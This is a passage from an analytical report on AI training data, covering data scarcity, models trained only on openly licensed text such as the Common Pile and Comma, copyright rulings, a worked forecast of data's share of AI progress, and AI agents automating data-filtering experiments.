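A lab that runs short of new text has several options. It can keep its text fixed and make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could add the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off, or almost three years of growth at the current rate, but the resulting models would cost more to run. The lab can also repeat its text, although gains diminish after about four passes, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition. Or it can train on synthetic text, which as of 2024 had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

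OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and code is one of those areas. The fall in loss is therefore compatible with a shortage of good human prose, since a lab could add a lot of real and synthetic code while running out of new web pages. Outsiders also can't check how much text OpenAI used, because the top size range in the EU's disclosure form starts at 10 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the estimated stock.

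Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading labs spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It hasn't reversed. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while Mercor's revenue from all its customers was running at about $2 billion a year. Either data isn't the bottleneck yet, or there isn't much more of it worth buying.

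### What it costs to train only on openly licensed text

A court, a government or website owners could also take text away from a lab. Experiments with models trained only on openly licensed text give some idea of how much capability the lab would lose.

The largest such collection is *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), an eight-terabyte dataset drawn from 30 sources that are in the public domain or carry a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share them. The sources include research papers, government documents, court decisions, old books, open-source code and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. Many web pages carry the wrong licence, often because somebody reposted a copyrighted work, so Kandpal and colleagues checked the thousand largest web domains by hand and dropped sources whose licence information they didn't trust. They also left out text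 written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed text.

Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each corpus, using the same recipe. A filtered and rebalanced version of the Common Pile beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every benchmark, and beat the Pile on all but two. FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages regardless of licence, was best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile beat FineWeb on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and scientific knowledge, but did much worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonSenseQA, which test everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues note that performance on HellaSwag depends on material such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which few people publish under an open licence.

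They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget, including the first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks, and was far ahead on code. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. Comma's architecture and settings closely follow Llama's, so the comparison is some evidence of how the training data affects performance.

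A lab restricted to this corpus in 2025 would thus have had data about as good as Meta's in 2023. At the 1.51-fold yearly gain from better public corpora, two years of curation is equivalent to about 2.3 times as much compute, or about 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This estimate is rough and doesn't reflect the uneven pattern across subjects, but it is well below the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models.

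At frontier scale, the larger problem is the quantity of data. The 2-trillion-token run already repeated some sources up to 16 times, and it used roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, about 6,000 times less than Grok 4. At about four characters per token, the whole Common Pile holds around 2 trillion tokens before filtering. A run the size of Grok 4 at the Chinchilla ratio would need 41 trillion tokens, or more than 20 passes over the dataset. Nobody has measured how much capability a model would lose from that much repetition, but earlier work suggests it would lose a lot.

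Later experiments support the results for small models. In *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), reference models trained on the Comma dataset or Common Corpus, another open dataset, did worse than those trained on any curated corpus of mixed or unspecified licence, at every scale tested. The exception was *MixtureVitae* (2025), a corpus of 211 billion tokens with a lot of instruction and reasoning material. Models trained on it averaged about 0.56 across 11 tasks, against 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu.

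Nearly all of MixtureVitae's catching up came from two tasks that are sensitive to instruction-like text, MMLU (0.39 against 0.26) and CommonSenseQA (0.49 against 0.21). On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59. MixtureVitae's rules are also looser than the Common Pile's, because it adds material with no explicit open licence that its makers judged to be low legal risk. The comparison suggests that the licence alone doesn't determine how good a corpus is, and that careful mixing can make up for some of the missing text.

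Using only permissively licensed data may reduce performance only slightly when a lab needs a little data for one task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared fine-tuning on 1,431 permissively licensed articles with fine-tuning on all 2,657 available. Using only the permissively licensed articles lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval of 0.3 to 2.1. Some of that loss presumably came from having fewer articles rather than from their licence.

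Other languages have much less open text. *The German Commons* (Schweter and Genêt, 2025) describes a German corpus of 154 billion tokens, about one twenty-fifth the size of the filtered English corpus DCLM-Baseline. Schweter and Genêt also argue that nobody could get consent from the people whose writing makes up a web-scale corpus, so a rule requiring it would in effect limit developers to collections like these.

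### Courts, crawler blocks and exclusive deals

Access to training data is already getting tighter. Kandpal and colleagues cite a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers, and a copyright complaint that forced the removal of the Pile. They also cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. In the EU, developers can mine public text unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) applies a stricter rule and includes only the parts of Common Crawl with permissive licences.

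American courts haven't settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books received final approval in July 2026. That is about two weeks of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate.

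A ruling against training on copyrighted text would slow many labs at once, so its effect on the gaps between them would depend on which labs could still use the text. Rich labs could buy licences, and labs in countries with looser rules could continue training on it. Labs that had already trained on the text would keep their models unless a court ordered otherwise.

Labs were already paying for some data by 2024. That year, Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, a forecaster at Epoch AI, had compared the use of public text to a "literal gold rush". Villalobos and colleagues doubted that labs would use private material such as instant messages on a large scale, because it raises legal problems and is divided among competing companies.

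Data from a company's own products is a more promising source of lasting advantage. For example, a lab that owns a coding tool can see which suggestions programmers keep, edit or delete, and a rival without a popular tool can't collect the same records. Training one model with the records and one without them would measure the gain, but only the lab could run that experiment.

The Manifund proposal presents access to data as a possible way to slow AI development. According to the proposal, if data alone accounts for a large part of the gain in efficiency, plans that restrict only algorithms or AI research would miss much of what drives progress, and rules about data would matter more. The proposed experiments include swapping corpora, training models with one recipe on a dataset from each year from 2014 to 2026, and having models of different ability generate datasets to see how the teacher's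 ability affects the student.

Governments could hardly take back public corpora that thousands of people have already downloaded, but they would have more influence over new material, including expert-written tasks, private archives and the outputs of frontier models. The effect of restricting this material is much harder to estimate, because experiments so far have mostly measured public text.

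### A worked forecast

A forecast needs the yearly growth of compute and the yearly gain from software, meaning algorithms and data together. Multiplying them gives the yearly growth in effective compute, and data's share of progress is

share = ln(gain from data) / ln(compute growth × software gain)

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In Patel and Han's corpus swaps, data and recipe together gave a software gain of 1.57 a year, so effective compute grows about 7.9-fold a year. Data accounts for a factor of 1.51 if it is added before the recipe, and 1.57/1.24, or about 1.27, if it is added after. On a log scale, data contributes between 0.24 and 0.41 of a total of 2.06, which is 11% to 20% of yearly progress.

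The result depends on the growth rates. With 4-fold compute growth, the range is 13% to 22%. Software may also improve much faster than 1.57-fold a year, because the swaps used small models and left out post-training. The standard study found about 3-fold a year, and Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10-fold including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. For these faster rates, the table assumes that data accounts for 72% of the software gain, the average from the corpus swaps.

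| Yearly software gain | Compute grows 2.5-fold | Compute grows 4-fold | Compute grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 17–30% | 13–22% | 11–20% |
| 3 | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 42% |

The 2.5-fold column shows what might happen if the leading labs could no longer outgrow the rest of the industry. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI notes that the top labs can grow faster than that only while their share of the world's chips is rising. Once they have most of the chips, their growth will depend on total chip production. Data's share of progress would then rise even if data improved no faster than before, because total progress would be smaller.

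Labs' actual progress provides another check on the forecast. By the conversion used earlier, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9.2 points on the ECI. If compute grows fivefold a year, an annual software gain of 1.57-fold predicts about 8 points a year, a 3-fold gain predicts 11, and a 10-fold gain predicts 16. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which would require a software gain of about 6.6-fold a year. If 72% of that gain came from data, data would account for 39% of total progress.

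Two assumptions behind that last figure are weak. The conversion comes from Llama models that had no reasoning training, and Epoch AI's rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year, less than the conversion predicts from fivefold compute alone. The 72% comes from pretraining very small models, but much of the 14 points came from reinforcement learning, and the corpus swaps don't show how much of its gains came from tasks, methods or compute.

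The shares count extra training tokens as compute. If half of each year's growth in compute, on a logarithmic scale, goes into more tokens, counting those tokens as data raises data's share from an average of 16% to about 55% in the fivefold case with a software gain of 1.57.

These are all shares of the field's yearly progress, and they don't carry over to the gap between two labs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. If training compute grew in proportion to spending, Anthropic's would grow by a third relative to OpenAI's each year, which is equivalent to about 1.1 points. If both labs' data improved at the same rate, data would explain 11% to 20% of each lab's progress and none of the change in the gap between them. Forecasting the gap requires knowing how the labs' data differs, which they keep secret.

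### AI systems that run data experiments

The forecast assumes that data keeps improving at its past rate. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested the pace could increase. Many past improvements in pretraining corpora look like ones that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI agent could propose a filter, apply it to a sample of text, train a small model on the result, compare the model's scores with a baseline, and use the results to propose the next filter.

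Labs have enough compute to run these tests in large numbers. Testing a set of examples for UltraFineWeb took about 110 GPU-hours, so a lab with 100,000 GPUs could run about 220 such tests a day on 1% of them. Human researchers would struggle to think up that many good candidates and check the results, so automating that work would remove a limit on how many tests a lab can usefully run.

Running 220 tests a day will produce about five false successes if noise alone makes a useless filter look two standard deviations better than the baseline 2.3% of the time. Repeating those few runs with new seeds would catch most of them. Filters that raise scores on the chosen benchmarks without making the model better at anything else are harder to catch, because they would do well on every test.

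The filter that does best in small tests can also be the wrong one for a large model. In the scaling experiments described earlier, the curves for different datasets often crossed as compute grew. Testing a filter at 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest DataComp-LM runs, would take at least 28,000 GPU-hours on chips that do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 250 times as many as a small test. The same 1,000 GPUs would finish fewer than one of these tests a day. At that scale the number of chips limits progress more than the number of researchers, so automated researchers would help less.

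This is part of a wider debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster. Ho explains that the answer depends on how much software progress an increase in research effort produces. If the returns are above a threshold, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and are very uncertain. Lorica notes that Jakub Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as soon as 2027. Such advances would reduce data's share of progress unless data improved just as fast.

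Patel and Han give a reason to expect data's contribution to slow down. There is only one internet, and selecting from a fixed collection of text can improve it only so much. Suppose the best possible selection from today's web were worth four times as much compute as the best current one. If selection improved by a factor of 1.51 a year, labs would reach that limit in about three and a half years. If AI agents tripled the speed, labs would reach it in a little over a year. The factor of four is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real figure, but for any fixed limit, automation changes only how soon labs reach it.

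Synthetic data could remove the limit by adding to the stock of data. Patel and Han didn't test it, and stress that they have no particular reason to think the gains from it are small. Labs are also starting to generate tasks automatically. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create post-training environments, including the tools, the tasks and the rubrics for scoring the tasks.

If models generated most new training data, the amount of data would depend mainly on how much compute a lab used to generate it. Data would then be easier to forecast, provided that analysts counted this compute. They would still need to know how much a model learns from each generated token, which could change whenever the model generating the data improved.
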